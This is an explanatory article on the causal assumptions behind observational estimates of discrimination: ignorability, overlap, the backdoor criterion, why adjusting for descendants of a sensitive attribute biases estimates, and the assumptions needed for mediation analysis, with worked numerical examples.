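# Unconfoundedness, conditional ignorability and the no-descendant condition in observational estimates of discrimination

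## What an estimate of discrimination from records has to assume

Discrimination, in the causal sense, means that a person's race, sex or other sensitive attribute changes a decision about that person. Researchers can test for it with an experiment, for instance by sending employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Often, though, they have only records of who applied, some facts about each applicant, and what a loan officer, a judge or an automated scoring system decided. An observational estimate of discrimination uses such records to estimate the attribute's effect on the decision. This requires assumptions about how the records came about, and most of these assumptions concern things that nobody recorded.

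Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants from one group and 50% from another. This 20-point gap alone doesn't show whether the lender discriminates, because the groups may differ in age, income or debts, and some of those differences may themselves result from belonging to the group. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) examines 89,465 mortgage records from New York State in 2022 and attributes about 77% of the racial gap in denials to an indirect pathway, in which race affects other characteristics that then affect the decision. This is a causal claim, and a table of denials by race could not establish it, even with more records.

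### Potential outcomes

Let A be the sensitive attribute, with values 0 and 1 for the two groups, and let Y be the decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The potential outcome Y(a) is the decision an applicant would have received if A had been a. Every applicant has two potential outcomes, Y(0) and Y(1), and the attribute has an effect on that applicant if the two differ. The average effect is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the average over the population.

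The records show at most one of the two potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), for each person. An applicant from group 1 received Y(1), and nobody observed Y(0). A later observation does not supply the missing outcome. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) makes the same point about prosecutors who read case files marked Black or White, where the same prosecutor's later decision does not supply the missing response.

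Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, give Y(a) a more mechanical definition. Describe the world by a set of equations, one per variable, each computing that variable from its causes and from unrecorded background factors. Delete the equation for A and put the value a in its place. Leave all the other equations alone, along with the person's background factors, and solve for Y. (Whether it makes sense to "set" a person's race at all is a matter of dispute.)

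### The assumptions and the adjustment formula

An analyst fills in the missing potential outcomes by comparing people who share background characteristics Z, such as age. The comparison is valid if three conditions hold.

Consistency means that the recorded decision is the potential outcome for the group the person belongs to, so if A = a, then Y = Y(a). This can fail when Y(a) is ambiguous. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, imagine an employer who discriminates only against women with a certain level of "femininity", so that being a woman has no single effect on hiring. Y(a) is also ambiguous when one person's outcome depends on who else applied, as it would if a lender had a fixed sum to lend.

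Conditional ignorability, which many authors call unconfoundedness, is the condition

Y(a) ⊥ A | Z, for a = 0 and a = 1,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "among people with the same". In the lending case, older applicants from group 1 would have had, as members of group 0, the same approval rate as the older applicants who really are in group 0. A randomised experiment makes this true by design. With records it is a claim about the world. Binkyte and colleagues word it as independence between the attribute and the outcome given the observable variables, and that loose wording is worth correcting, because read literally it would mean that no gap remains after adjustment. Ignorability concerns the potential outcomes. It is compatible with any amount of discrimination.

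Overlap, or positivity, requires that every kind of applicant could occur in either group: P(A = a | Z = z) > 0 for each a and for every z that occurs in the population.

The adjustment formula follows in three steps. Start by averaging within each value of Z and then across values:

E[Y(a)] = Σ_z E[Y(a) | Z = z] P(Z = z).

This is ordinary probability and needs no causal assumption. Next, restrict each inner average to the people who actually have A = a:

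E[Y(a)] = Σ_z E[Y(a) | A = a, Z = z] P(Z = z).

Ignorability permits this, since within a value of Z the group makes no difference to the average of Y(a). Overlap guarantees that there are such people to average over. Finally, consistency allows the recorded Y to replace Y(a):

E[Y(a)] = Σ_z E[Y | A = a, Z = z] P(Z = z).

Records can now supply every term on the right-hand side. Statisticians call this kind of result identification, meaning that the distribution of the observed data determines the causal quantity under stated assumptions.

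Now put numbers to the lender.

| Applicants | Approval rate in both groups | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 80% | 75% | 25% |
| Younger | 40% | 25% | 75% |

The raw rate for group 0 is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70%. For group 1 it is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50%. The formula replaces each group's own age mix with the age mix of all applicants. If the groups are equally large, half of all applicants are older, and both adjusted rates come to 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60%. With unequal groups the 60% would change and the adjusted gap would still be zero, because the lender treats the groups alike at each age. So if age is all that needs adjusting for, group membership had no effect on approval here. (The lender may still owe younger applicants an explanation.)

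Adjustment can also reveal a gap. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, describe a hypothetical system that decides which teachers a school district fires. The sensitive attribute is whether a teacher started the year with a low-scoring class. Overall, the system fires 5.8% of teachers with low-scoring classes and 5.8% of those with high-scoring ones. In rich neighbourhoods, it fires 25% of teachers with low-scoring classes and 6.75% of those with high-scoring ones, but few teachers there have low-scoring classes, so the raw rates hide the difference. After adjustment for neighbourhood, the rates are 13% and about 4.4%, a gap of nearly nine percentage points.

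### Causal graphs and the backdoor criterion

The formula does not determine which variables belong in Z, so analysts draw a causal graph to decide. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first may directly affect the second. A two-headed arrow marks unrecorded background factors that two variables share. Plečko and Bareinboim stress that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows, because omitting an arrow rules out an effect, while including one only allows for an effect that may be zero.

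Most of the vocabulary comes from a hiring example by Binkyte and colleagues, in which the attribute is a candidate's political belief and the employer may favour conservatives.

- A confounder creates an association between attribute and decision that is not an effect of the attribute, and the attribute does not affect it. Here it is socioeconomic status. Richer candidates tend to be more conservative, and they also went to better-known universities.
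- A mediator lies on the way from attribute to decision. Political belief may affect how much community service a candidate does, and the employer may value community service.
- A collider on a path has arrows entering from both sides. Liberals are more likely to be active in a labour union, and so are people who got the job. If the data come from union records, the conservatives in them are there largely because the employer hired them, and conservatives will seem to do better than they do.
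- A descendant of the attribute is anything it affects, at any remove. Community service is one, and so is a reference letter that a candidate earned through it.

A backdoor path is a path between the attribute and the decision that begins with an arrow into the attribute, such as belief ← socioeconomic status → hiring. This path contributes to the association between belief and hiring but is not part of belief's effect, and holding socioeconomic status fixed blocks it. An analyst can block a path by holding fixed any variable on it that is not a collider on that path. A collider already blocks the path, and holding fixed the collider or one of its descendants opens it.

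Judea Pearl's backdoor criterion turns this into a test for Z. A set of variables Z satisfies it if

1. no variable in Z is a descendant of A, and
2. Z blocks every backdoor path between A and Y.

If the graph is right and Z satisfies the back-door criterion, conditional ignorability holds given Z, and with consistency and overlap the adjustment formula gives the attribute's total effect. The criterion excludes descendants of the attribute because adjusting for them can remove part of the effect or create a spurious association. In the lending example, the graph has a two-headed arrow between group and age and an arrow from age to approval, so age satisfies the criterion. If group membership affects income, then income is a descendant of the attribute and fails the criterion.

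### How race or sex can have a confounder

Hardly anything causes a person's race or sex in the everyday sense, but shared background is enough to create a backdoor path between race and an outcome. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, found that almost all the counterfactual fairness models they reviewed rule out such confounding, explicitly or by implication. Those models assume that the attribute shares no hidden cause with anything else, which gives ignorability without adjustment, a property one normally expects only from a randomised trial.

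Ancestry is the clearest example of confounding. Fawkes and colleagues point out that a child's race is associated with the family's education, socioeconomic position and neighbourhood, which all affect later outcomes and are not caused by the child's race. Adding the parents' race to the graph moves the problem back one generation, because the parents' race was associated with the same factors. For the same reason, *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* acknowledges that socioeconomic position at birth may confound the effect of race, through earlier social and historical processes.

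Birth cohort and migration work similarly. A group that grew through recent immigration or high birth rates is younger on average, and age affects loan decisions, health and many other outcomes. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) treats age as a confounder in a study of deaths in intensive care. Indigenous patients in Australia were on average 13.6 years younger than other patients, and African-American patients at a Boston hospital were 6.3 years younger than white patients. Some of that difference may arise because minority patients fall seriously ill earlier in life, in which case age among admitted patients is partly a result of the attribute. Age is therefore harder to classify as a confounder here than in the general population.

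Sex is close to random at birth, so Binkyte and colleagues conclude that a simple comparison of men and women can estimate the total effect of biological sex. That holds for a whole population, but records rarely cover one. Among law school applicants, the example Fawkes and colleagues use, ignorability would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, they would have gone to college, taken the admission test and earned grades just as the women who applied did. If society steers women away from law, the women who apply anyway are unusual, and the comparison is biased. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) lists age, race and nationality as confounders of gender in data on US government employees. None of these causes a person's gender, so any association presumably arises through who enters that workforce.

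This kind of selection can affect race and origin too. People appear in an immigrant dataset only because they migrated, so *Adjusting for outcome risk factors in immigrant datasets* builds its graphs of such data around collider paths. In *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions adjusting for confounding*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2013) warn that selected populations make race effects harder to interpret in general.

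Differences among decision-makers can also cause confounding. If prosecutors in heavily policed boroughs both receive more Black defendants' files and charge more readily, a comparison of charging rates mixes the effect of the defendant's race with differences among prosecutors, as *Which Effect of Race?* explains. The analyst would need to know who handled each file to separate the two, because no information about the defendants would be enough.

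### What the records can and cannot check

An analyst can check overlap by counting. If the records contain older applicants from group 0 but none from group 1, the formula requires an average that cannot be computed. When there are few records, such a gap may be due to chance, but it may also be structural, in which case more data would not fill it. Binkyte and colleagues give the example of an ethnic group whose members have no chance of a Harvard degree because of long-standing discrimination and poverty.

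Ignorability, however, cannot be checked from the lending records. They show 80% approval for older applicants in both groups. One explanation is that the lender ignores group. Another is that older applicants in group 1 have more savings, which the records omit, and would have had a 90% approval rate as members of group 0, but the lender holds them to a harsher standard that lowers their rate to 80%. Both explanations produce identical records and differ only in the average of Y(0) among older members of group 1, which nobody observed. Even a million more applications would only make the two 80% figures more precise. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a general theorem that observational data alone almost never determine the distribution of potential outcomes.

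*The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (2026) therefore states a weaker assumption for observational data, that ignorability holds given the recorded variables together with some unrecorded ones, U. This is easier to believe, but researchers can no longer use the formula because they cannot adjust for U.

Evidence can sometimes refute ignorability. Fawkes and colleagues refuted it for the Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census that fairness researchers often reuse. Women are 33% of the dataset and about 51% of the population. If sex is as good as random in the population, and ignorability holds within the dataset without adjustment, then a woman with any given characteristics has at most a 0.475 chance of entering the dataset. But the dataset included everyone in the census who met fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours, so women who met those rules had a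 chance of 1. They also note that passing this test does not establish that ignorability holds.

A causal graph has to come at least partly from outside knowledge, because algorithms that infer one from data can give different results. *Causal Humility* (2026) ran three common ones on the Adult data and found that causal paths from attributes such as race and sex to salary could appear under one method and be absent or unresolved under another. Ho (2025), in *Regression adjustment for causal inference*, similarly advises medical researchers to choose what to adjust for based on causal assumptions and not to leave the choice to the data alone.

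### Total, direct and indirect effects

So far "the effect" has meant the total effect. When mediators W matter, such as an applicant's income, researchers also separate out the part of the effect that passes through W. In this example, W(0) is the income the applicant would have had as a member of group 0, and Y(1, W(0)) is the decision the same applicant would receive as a member of group 1 with that income.

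| Effect | Definition | Question about the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Total | E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] | How would approval change if group membership were different, along with everything that follows from it? |
| Direct | E[Y(1, W(0))] − E[Y(0)] | How would approval change if group membership were different and income stayed as it would be in group 0? |
| Indirect | E[Y(0, W(1))] − E[Y(0)] | How would approval change if only income moved to what it would be in group 1? |

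Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, use "spurious effect" for the raw gap minus the total effect. In the lending example, the spurious effect is the entire 20 points. They also note that the direct and indirect effects, as defined here, add up to the total effect in linear models but may not in other models.

The best-known example is graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 34% of female applicants, but rates within departments were about equal. Women had applied more often to competitive departments. If nothing confounds gender in those records, the total effect of gender was ten points against women and the direct effect was near zero. Both numbers are right, but whether a university should answer for the part of the effect that comes from choice of department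 is a legal and moral question that can't be settled by arithmetic.

Dividing the disparity into parts changes the interpretation more in the intensive care study. Indigenous patients in Australia died slightly more often than others, by 0.4 percentage points, whereas African-American patients in Boston died less often than white patients, by 0.8 points. Yet each part of the disparity has the same direction in both countries. Age and the other confounders favoured minority patients (by 1.8 points in Australia and 1.1 in Boston), while worse health and more urgent admissions disadvantaged them (by 2.7 and 1.3). The remaining direct effect favoured them by 0.5 and 1.0 points. Plečko and colleagues suspect that this direct effect reflects who reaches intensive care, since poor access to primary care may send minority patients there with conditions that a family doctor could have caught.

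Such divisions depend heavily on which variables are treated as confounders and which as mediators. Berarducci and colleagues analysed gender and income in the Adult data twice. With education as the confounder and working hours as the mediator, women were about 19 points more likely to have a low income, and about 16 of those points were a direct effect. With relationship status and native country as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators, the gap was 17 points but the total effect was only half a point. The second result is weak evidence of equal treatment because relationship status in that dataset includes "husband" and "wife", which nearly determine a person's sex, so overlap is close to failing.

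Dividing an effect into direct and indirect parts also requires assuming that the mediator and the decision have no unrecorded common cause, an assumption that estimating the total effect does not require. If income is the mediator, for example, an applicant's financial discipline could raise both income and the chance of approval, and lenders seldom record it.

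## Why a confounder must not be a descendant of the sensitive attribute

The backdoor criterion excludes from Z every variable that the sensitive attribute affects. Researchers accept this rule when the goal is to estimate the total effect, but they disagree about which variables it covers. The rule still needs a proof because the practice it forbids seems reasonable. For example, an analyst who finds a pay gap between two groups might then compare only employees in the same job grade. This seems to make the comparison fairer, but it breaks the rule if the attribute affects job grade.

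### How adjustment loses an effect or invents one

Suppose nothing confounds the sensitive attribute's effect on the outcome, so the unadjusted difference in outcomes between the groups is the total effect. An analyst who adjusts for a descendant W of the attribute can miss an effect that exists or find one that doesn't. Two small graphs prove this.

In the graph A → W → Y, the attribute affects the outcome only through the mediator W. An employer might pay strictly by grade but promote one group less often. Once we know a person's grade, the group adds no information about pay, so P(y | a, w) = P(y | w). The adjustment formula becomes

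Σ_w P(y | a, w) P(w) = Σ_w P(y | w) P(w) = P(y).

The group, a, no longer appears in the formula, so the formula gives both groups the same pay and an effect of zero, however large the real effect is. Holding a mediator fixed removes whatever part of the effect passes through it. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) call this overcontrol bias in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*.

In the graph A → W ← U → Y, U is an unrecorded variable such as ability. The attribute A has no effect on Y, and in the whole workforce it is independent of U. But W is a collider, so A and U become associated among people with the same W. If an employer promotes most of group 0 and only the most able members of group 1, then the members of group 1 in the upper grade are more able than their colleagues there. If ability also raises pay, they will earn more than those colleagues, and the analyst will find an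 effect of group on pay that does not exist, because of collider bias.

Potential outcomes show what the two errors have in common. Let W(a) be the grade a person would have had as a member of group a. With no confounding, the pay gap at grade w is

E[Y | A = 1, W = w] − E[Y | A = 0, W = w] = E[Y(1) | W(1) = w] − E[Y(0) | W(0) = w].

An effect is a difference between two outcomes for the same people, but these two averages are over different people. One is over those who would reach grade w as members of group 1, and the other is over those who would reach it as members of group 0. If the attribute does not affect W, then W(1) = W(0) for everyone, so both averages are over the same people.

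Randomising the attribute would not remove this bias, since the derivation already assumes there is no confounding. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, imagine a school that randomly assigns students to a civics class meant to raise voter turnout. The researchers then compare only students who have little interest in politics afterwards. Students who are still uninterested after taking the class are mostly those least likely to vote, often from poorer families. The uninterested students who did not take it are a more mixed group. The class may therefore seem to lower turnout even if it raised it.

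### A worked example with job grades

Let A = 1 for employees in a disadvantaged group, let S be job grade (a mediator) and let U be ability, which nobody recorded. Suppose

S = aA + bU + e

Y = cA + dS + fU,

where e stands for everything else that affects a person's grade. Ability is independent of group, and e is independent of both. Set a = −1, b = 1, c = −1, d = 1 and f = 2, give U and e a variance of 1 each, and count pay in thousands of dollars a year.

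Being in group 1 lowers an employee's grade by one (a = −1), and each grade adds $1,000 to pay (d = 1, in thousands of dollars). The employer also pays members of group 1 $1,000 less than others of the same grade and ability, so the direct effect is c = −1. The total effect is c + da = −1 − 1 = −2. Since ability and luck are the same on average in both groups, the raw pay gap is also −2, and an analyst can estimate the total effect correctly without adjusting for anything.

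What happens in a regression of pay on group and grade? It has no column for ability, so the coefficients on group and grade absorb whatever those two variables predict about it. Take the effect of group out of grade and what remains is S − aA = bU + e. The best linear prediction of ability from this remainder is k(S − aA), where

k = b var(U) / (b² var(U) + var(e)) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5.

Put that prediction in place of U in the pay equation:

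Y = cA + dS + fk(S − aA) + error = (c − fak)A + (d + fk)S + error.

The coefficient on group is c − fak = −1 − (2 × −1 × 0.5) = 0, so the regression shows no gap even though the employer costs members of group 1 $2,000 a year.

Comparing two employees at grade 0 shows why. For the one from group 0, ability and luck add up to 0, and the best guess of their ability is 0. The one from group 1 started a grade lower, so ability and luck must add up to 1, and on average half of that is ability. At equal grade, members of the disadvantaged group therefore have half a unit more ability on average. Each unit of ability is worth $2,000, so their extra ability earns them $1,000, which exactly offsets, and so hides, the $1,000 that the employer withholds.

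Overcontrol moves the estimate from −2 to −1 by removing the effect of slower promotion, and collider bias moves it from −1 to 0. The regression also gives the wrong answer for an analyst who wants only the direct effect, which is −1. Recovering that effect would require a measure of ability.

The error does not always favour the employer. The table changes one or two coefficients at a time and leaves the rest alone.

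| Situation | Total effect | Direct effect | Estimate at equal grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Ability does not affect pay (f = 0) | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Equal pay for equal grade and ability (c = 0) | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Group 1 is promoted more readily (a = 1) | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Group 1 is promoted more readily, with equal pay (a = 1, c = 0) | +1 | 0 | −1 |

When f = 0, there is no collider bias and the regression correctly estimates the direct effect. When c = 0, the employer discriminates only in promotion, yet the regression shows a $1,000 pay premium for the disadvantaged group. If the employer promotes group 1 more readily, perhaps to meet a representation target, its members at each grade are on average less able than their colleagues. The regression then estimates twice the direct effect or, in the last row, shows a pay penalty for a group that gains overall from its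 membership. Adjusting for grade can therefore overstate discrimination as well as understate it, so it cannot be defended as the cautious choice.

The estimate differs from the direct effect by −fak, so the sign of this error depends on a, b and f together. If ability raises both grade and pay, a disadvantage in promotion hides discrimination in pay and an advantage exaggerates it. An unrecorded trait that raises grade but lowers pay would reverse this. Loyalty may be such a trait, if loyal employees win promotion but earn less because they never threaten to leave. Cinelli and colleagues derive the same error for variables scaled to a variance of 1. In the notation used here, it is −abf/(1 − a²), which grows quickly in size as the attribute comes closer to determining the mediator.

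Epidemiologists have argued for years about a case that may have this structure. Babies born to smokers die more often than other babies, but among babies with a low birth weight, those born to smokers die less often. Cinelli and colleagues explain how this could happen even if smoking has no benefit. If the mother of a low-weight baby didn't smoke, the low weight is more likely to come from something like malnutrition, which may be deadlier than smoking.

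### From Rosenbaum's warning to Pearl's criterion

Warnings against this kind of adjustment go back at least to the statistician Paul Rosenbaum's *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable* (1984), which was less absolute than the rule that grew out of it. Rosenbaum wrote that in an observational study, adjusting only for variables that precede the treatment can give a biased estimate, and so can adding variables that follow it, "but for quite different reasons". He named two circumstances in which adding a later variable may be advisable. The first is when it is a plausible stand-in for an earlier variable that nobody recorded, as test scores in the second year of high school might be for scores before high school. The second is when the groups differ greatly on a later variable that the treatment should hardly have affected, such as hormone use in one of his examples, because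 this suggests that the groups differed from the start.

Adjusting for a stand-in for an unrecorded confounder can move the estimate towards or away from the truth if group membership affects the stand-in. Suppose the confounder is family wealth at birth, Z, which is one unit lower on average in group 1. Pay is Y = −2A + Z, so the total effect is −2, but the raw gap is −3. The analyst has a school test score, L = Z + pA, where p is the effect of group membership on the score through, say, unequal treatment at school. The score has no effect on pay. Since Z = L − pA, a regression on group and score gives Y = (−2 − p)A + L. With p = −0.5 the estimate is −1.5, which is closer to the truth than the raw gap. With p = −1.5 it is −0.5, which is further away. If p is negative, the truth lies between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates, but the analyst can't tell which is closer because p can't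 be determined from the records. Rosenbaum therefore held that an analyst who adjusts in this way will typically need to repeat the analysis over a range of plausible values for the treatment's effect on the later variable.

Rosenbaum's exceptions do not contradict the rule, because they concern studies in which the analyst has no valid set of confounders and has to choose between two biased estimates. The 1984 paper lacked a general procedure for deciding which sets are valid. Judea Pearl's backdoor criterion supplied one in 1995, and two analysts who apply it to the same graph must agree on which sets are valid.

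Economists call this the problem of "bad controls", a term associated with the textbooks of Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke. They define a bad control as a variable that could itself be an outcome of the treatment, and a good control as one that was already fixed when the treatment was determined. This definition is easy to remember and makes the job-grade mistake easy to spot. But a rule based on timing would exclude nearly everything in a personnel file when the treatment is race or sex, and people often disagree about which of those variables the attribute affects.

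Cinelli and colleagues object that a variable need not precede the attribute to be a good control, and that preceding it is not enough. Birthplace, for example, does not result from ethnicity but can still be a bad control. Where the ancestors came from may affect both a person's ethnicity and where the family settled. The parents' ambition may also affect where they settled, and later the child's pay. Birthplace is then a collider on the path ethnicity ← ancestry → birthplace ← ambition → pay, and adjusting for it opens a path that was blocked. If birthplace also affects pay directly, which seems likely, leaving it out keeps one backdoor path open and including it opens another. The no-descendant condition is therefore only half of the backdoor criterion, and an analyst who has met it still has to check that the controls block every backdoor path.

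Researchers who know this rule still break it. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In 35, the researchers adjusted for a variable that the treatment could have affected, or used one to select cases. In nine of those 35, the article's own results showed that the treatment had affected the variable. Montgomery and colleagues expect the practice to be more common in observational research, where it is often less clear when the treatment happened.

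Imai and Jiang (2020) apply the same rule to algorithmic fairness in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision would have been the same had the person's attribute been different. They note that one cannot simply test this among people who share characteristics that the attribute affects, because doing so introduces post-treatment bias. Their own criterion, principal fairness, asks whether groups receive the same decisions among people whom the decision would affect in the same way. Because this criterion makes no claim about the attribute's effect, the rule does not limit which variables an analyst may hold fixed when testing it. However, Imai and Jiang warn that if those variables are good proxies for the attribute, discrimination that works through them may pass the test.

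### Proxies for a mediator

An analyst can break the rule without controlling for a mediator. *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) defines overadjustment bias to include control for a "descending proxy" of a mediator, meaning a variable that the mediator affects. Suppose the analyst leaves out job grade but controls for the size of each employee's office, which depends on grade. Although office size has no effect on pay, controlling for it partly controls for grade, because people with offices of the same size tend to have similar grades.

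The better a proxy office size is for grade, the more of the effect the regression removes. Suppose grade carries the attribute's whole effect on pay. Let r be the correlation between attribute and grade, and q the correlation between grade and office size. In the linear model of Cinelli and colleagues, the regression retains a share (1 − q²)/(1 − r²q²) of the effect. With r = 0.5, that share is 0.36/0.84, or about 43%, when q = 0.8, and about 13% when q = 0.95.

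After deleting the obvious mediators from a dataset, an analyst still has to ask what determined each remaining variable before adjusting for it. A credit score, a manager's rating or the output of another algorithm may summarise many variables that the sensitive attribute affected.

### Why good prediction is no reason to adjust

Analysts often choose control variables by how well they predict the outcome, which can bias the estimate. In the job-grade example, a regression of pay on group alone leaves an unexplained variance of 10. Adding grade reduces this to 2, but it also moves the estimate from the correct −2 to 0. Grade predicts pay so well partly because it carries information about ability, which is also why controlling for it biases the estimate.

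Consequences of the outcome predict it better still. An employee's tax bill, for example, predicts pay very well because pay determines it. In the linear model of Cinelli and colleagues, if the correlation is 0.3 between attribute and pay and 0.9 between pay and the tax bill, adjusting for the bill reduces the estimated effect to about a fifth of its true size. But if the attribute has no effect on pay, and the tax bill depends on the attribute only through pay, the adjusted estimate is also zero. The adjusted regression can therefore still test whether there is any effect, though it can't measure its size.

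Once the analyst has closed the backdoor paths and excluded descendants of the sensitive attribute, adjusting for good predictors of the outcome can make the estimate more precise. *Directed Acyclic Graphs*, a chapter of an online textbook on causal inference, shows this with a simulation in which the true effect is 1,000 and three recorded variables, none of them affected by the treatment, could be used to block the backdoor paths. Over 1,000 runs, adjusting for a variable that does not itself affect the outcome gave estimates centred on 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 22. Adjusting instead for the two variables that do affect the outcome reduced the standard deviation to about 0.1 and left the average unchanged. However, a variable's predictive power does not show whether adjusting for it gives a valid estimate.

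### Descendants that do no harm

As a statement of what the mathematics requires, the no-descendant condition is slightly too strict. Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, found the exact limit. For a single attribute, their adjustment criterion requires that

1. no variable in Z lies on a causal path from A to Y, or is a descendant of a variable other than A on such a path, and
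2. Z blocks every non-causal path between A and Y.

The outcome is on every causal path, so the first condition also excludes the outcome's consequences. The criterion is complete. If Z satisfies it, conditional ignorability holds and the adjustment formula is correct in every model with that graph. Otherwise, the formula is wrong in at least one such model. The proof of this last part has two cases, which correspond to overcontrol and collider bias. When Z fails the criterion, the formula may still be correct in a particular model if errors happen to cancel, but the graph gives no reason to expect that.

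A graph with two arrows is enough to show a harmless descendant: C ← A → Y. Let C be membership of a staff network for the disadvantaged group. The attribute affects whether people join, but suppose joining has no effect on pay and shares no other cause with it. Within each group, members and non-members then have the same distribution of pay, so P(y | a, c) = P(y | a), and

Σ_c P(y | a, c) P(c) = P(y | a) Σ_c P(c) = P(y | a).

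Nothing confounds the attribute in this graph, so P(y | a) is the correct answer. Adjusting for C breaks Pearl's rule and changes nothing.

Adjusting for network membership, C, is valid only if two arrows are missing from the causal graph. If the network helps its members win raises, C is a mediator and adjusting for it removes part of the effect. C is a collider if confident people are more likely both to join and to negotiate, and adjusting for it then introduces bias. An analyst would have to rule out both possibilities, but nobody recorded the traits involved in the second. Even if both are ruled out, the estimate becomes less precise when few people outside the disadvantaged group join, because the analyst has few cases to compare among members.

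Analysts also gain almost nothing by adjusting for descendants of the sensitive attribute. Shpitser and colleagues proved that if an adjustment set Z is valid in every model with a given graph, it remains valid after every descendant of the attribute is dropped, and the remaining set satisfies the backdoor criterion. Excluding all descendants is therefore the simpler and safer rule, and it never prevents an analyst from identifying a total effect that adjustment could identify.

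The broader criterion is most useful when the order of events is unknown. Shpitser and colleagues imagine a drug study in which patients' long-term alcohol abuse may have come before or after the drug. If it came before, it is a confounder. If it came after, it is a harmless descendant, because it had no time to damage the liver before doctors measured the outcome. Adjusting for it is correct in both cases. Few variables in discrimination studies are likely to fit this pattern, because a variable that matters to an employer or lender usually matters regardless of when it arose.

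The proof that adjusting for descendants is unnecessary also assumes that the records cover everyone. If the attribute affects who gets into the records, the data already hold a descendant fixed, and adjusting for another one can sometimes remove the resulting bias. Suppose the pay data come from a survey that network members and ambitious people are more likely to answer. Using only the survey's respondents opens the path group → network → survey ← ambition → pay, and adjusting for network membership closes it.

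## How backdoor paths from mediators are blocked

In the job-grade example, an analyst who records ability and adds it to the regression blocks the path grade ← ability → pay and recovers the direct effect of −1. Unconfoundedness of the attribute does not block this path, because the path begins with an arrow into the mediator and does not pass through the attribute. Even if an experimenter could assign group membership at random, the path would stay open because grades would still depend on ability.

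The same problem arises in medical trials. *Mediation Analysis* (VanderWeele, 2016) describes a randomised trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. After three months, the patients who had received therapy had milder symptoms, but more of them were also taking antidepressants. If therapy worked only by getting people to take the drugs, a cheaper programme could replace it. A regression of symptoms on therapy and drug use seemed to show that antidepressants make depression worse, and that the direct effect of therapy was larger than its total effect. The patients taking the drugs were almost certainly those in the most difficult circumstances, such as bereavement. Randomisation had balanced those circumstances between patients with and without therapy, but not between patients who took antidepressants and those who didn't.

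### The conditions

VanderWeele gives four conditions for a causal reading of direct and indirect effects. In the job-grade setting they are:

1. The analyst has adjusted for everything that confounds group and pay.
2. The analyst has adjusted for everything that confounds group and grade.
3. The analyst has adjusted for everything that confounds grade and pay.
4. Group membership affects none of the variables that confound grade and pay.

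Random assignment of the attribute would guarantee only conditions 1 and 2. Condition 4, unlike the others, can fail even when the analyst has measured every variable involved. VanderWeele notes that it becomes less plausible as more time passes between the exposure and the mediator. This is a serious problem for race or sex, because decades of schooling, work and changes in health come between birth and a promotion.

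Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, put the conditions into two lines and call them sequential ignorability. With W for the mediator and Z for variables that the attribute does not affect,

{Y(a′, w), W(a)} ⊥ A | Z

Y(a′, w) ⊥ W(a) | A = a, Z

for every w and for a and a′ equal to 0 or 1. The top line makes group membership as good as random among people with the same Z. The bottom line makes grade as good as random among people with the same Z and the same group. Overlap also has to hold for the mediator, so every grade must be possible in both groups at each value of Z. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may be too strong for many studies, and that even a randomised experiment cannot test them directly.

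Judea Pearl thinks they are stronger than necessary. In *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, Pearl (2014) requires a set Z that the attribute does not affect and that removes the confounding between mediator and outcome. The analyst may then use other variables, or other methods, to estimate the attribute's effect on the mediator and the joint effect of attribute and mediator on the outcome. Nor must the variables in Z come before the attribute, as long as the attribute doesn't affect them. This matters for race and sex, which precede nearly everything in a personnel file. (The analyst can't choose the sets quite independently, because adjusting for a variable that blocks one path may open another.)

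### The assumption across two worlds

The direct effect E[Y(1, W(0))] − E[Y(0)] is called the natural direct effect. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland formalised it in 1992 as the "pure direct effect", and Pearl later renamed it. It leaves each person at the grade they would have reached in group 0, whereas a controlled direct effect, E[Y(1, w)] − E[Y(0, w)], puts everyone at the same grade w. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) applies the natural direct effect to sex discrimination in hiring, where it is the expected change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as though they were women's.

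The trouble lies in Y(1, W(0)), which joins a person's pay in one group to the same person's grade in the other. Nobody ever has such a career. To estimate its average, analysts usually assume

Y(1, w) ⊥ W(0) | Z, for every w.

The cross-world independence assumption requires that, among people with the same Z, the grade someone would reach in group 0 be independent of what that person would earn in group 1 at grade w. Unrecorded ability violates this assumption, since abler people would reach higher grades in group 0 and also earn more at grade w in group 1. Sequential ignorability contains the same assumption, because a′ may differ from a in its last line.

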